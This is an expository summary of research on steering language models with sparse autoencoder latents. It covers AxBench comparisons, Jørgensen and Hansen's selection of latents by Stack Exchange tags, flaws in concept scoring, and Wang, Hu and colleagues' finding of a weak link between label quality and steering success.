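In *AxBench*, instructing the model to include the concept worked better than every other method, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, came next. SAEs did worse than simple baselines. This is strong evidence against using SAE latents as the default way to control a model, but weaker evidence about what they represent, because the latents' labels came from automated descriptions of the text that activates them. A low score may mean that the latent does something its label doesn't describe.

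Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by choosing the labels differently. They ran the SAE on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. It remained below prompting, despite the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The method also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct poorly.

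The scores can be too low or too high. One answer, written with a "cavalry" latent, replaced the chicken in an ambiguous sentence with a horse and got 0 for the concept. Another, a review of a symphony concert written with a "poster" latent, called the concert a series of "bold orchestral posters" and got 1. Since inserting the word where it makes no sense still earned credit, a good score doesn't show whether a latent represents a concept or only its name.

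Wang, Hu and colleagues asked whether SAEs with more readable latents are better at steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, scored the labels of 1,000 latents from each, and steered with 100. They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels was also better at steering in roughly 65% of pairs. They then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of 2, but τ fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

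These figures compare averages across whole SAEs, so they can't show whether, within one SAE, a latent with an accurate label steers better than one with a poor label. Jørgensen and Hansen come closer to testing this. When they dropped the requirement that latents influence the output, performance fell only modestly. Latents chosen only because their activity matched a human tag still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even when both kept their original automated labels. At least for topics common enough to have their own tag, what a latent responds to gives some indication of how it affects the output.
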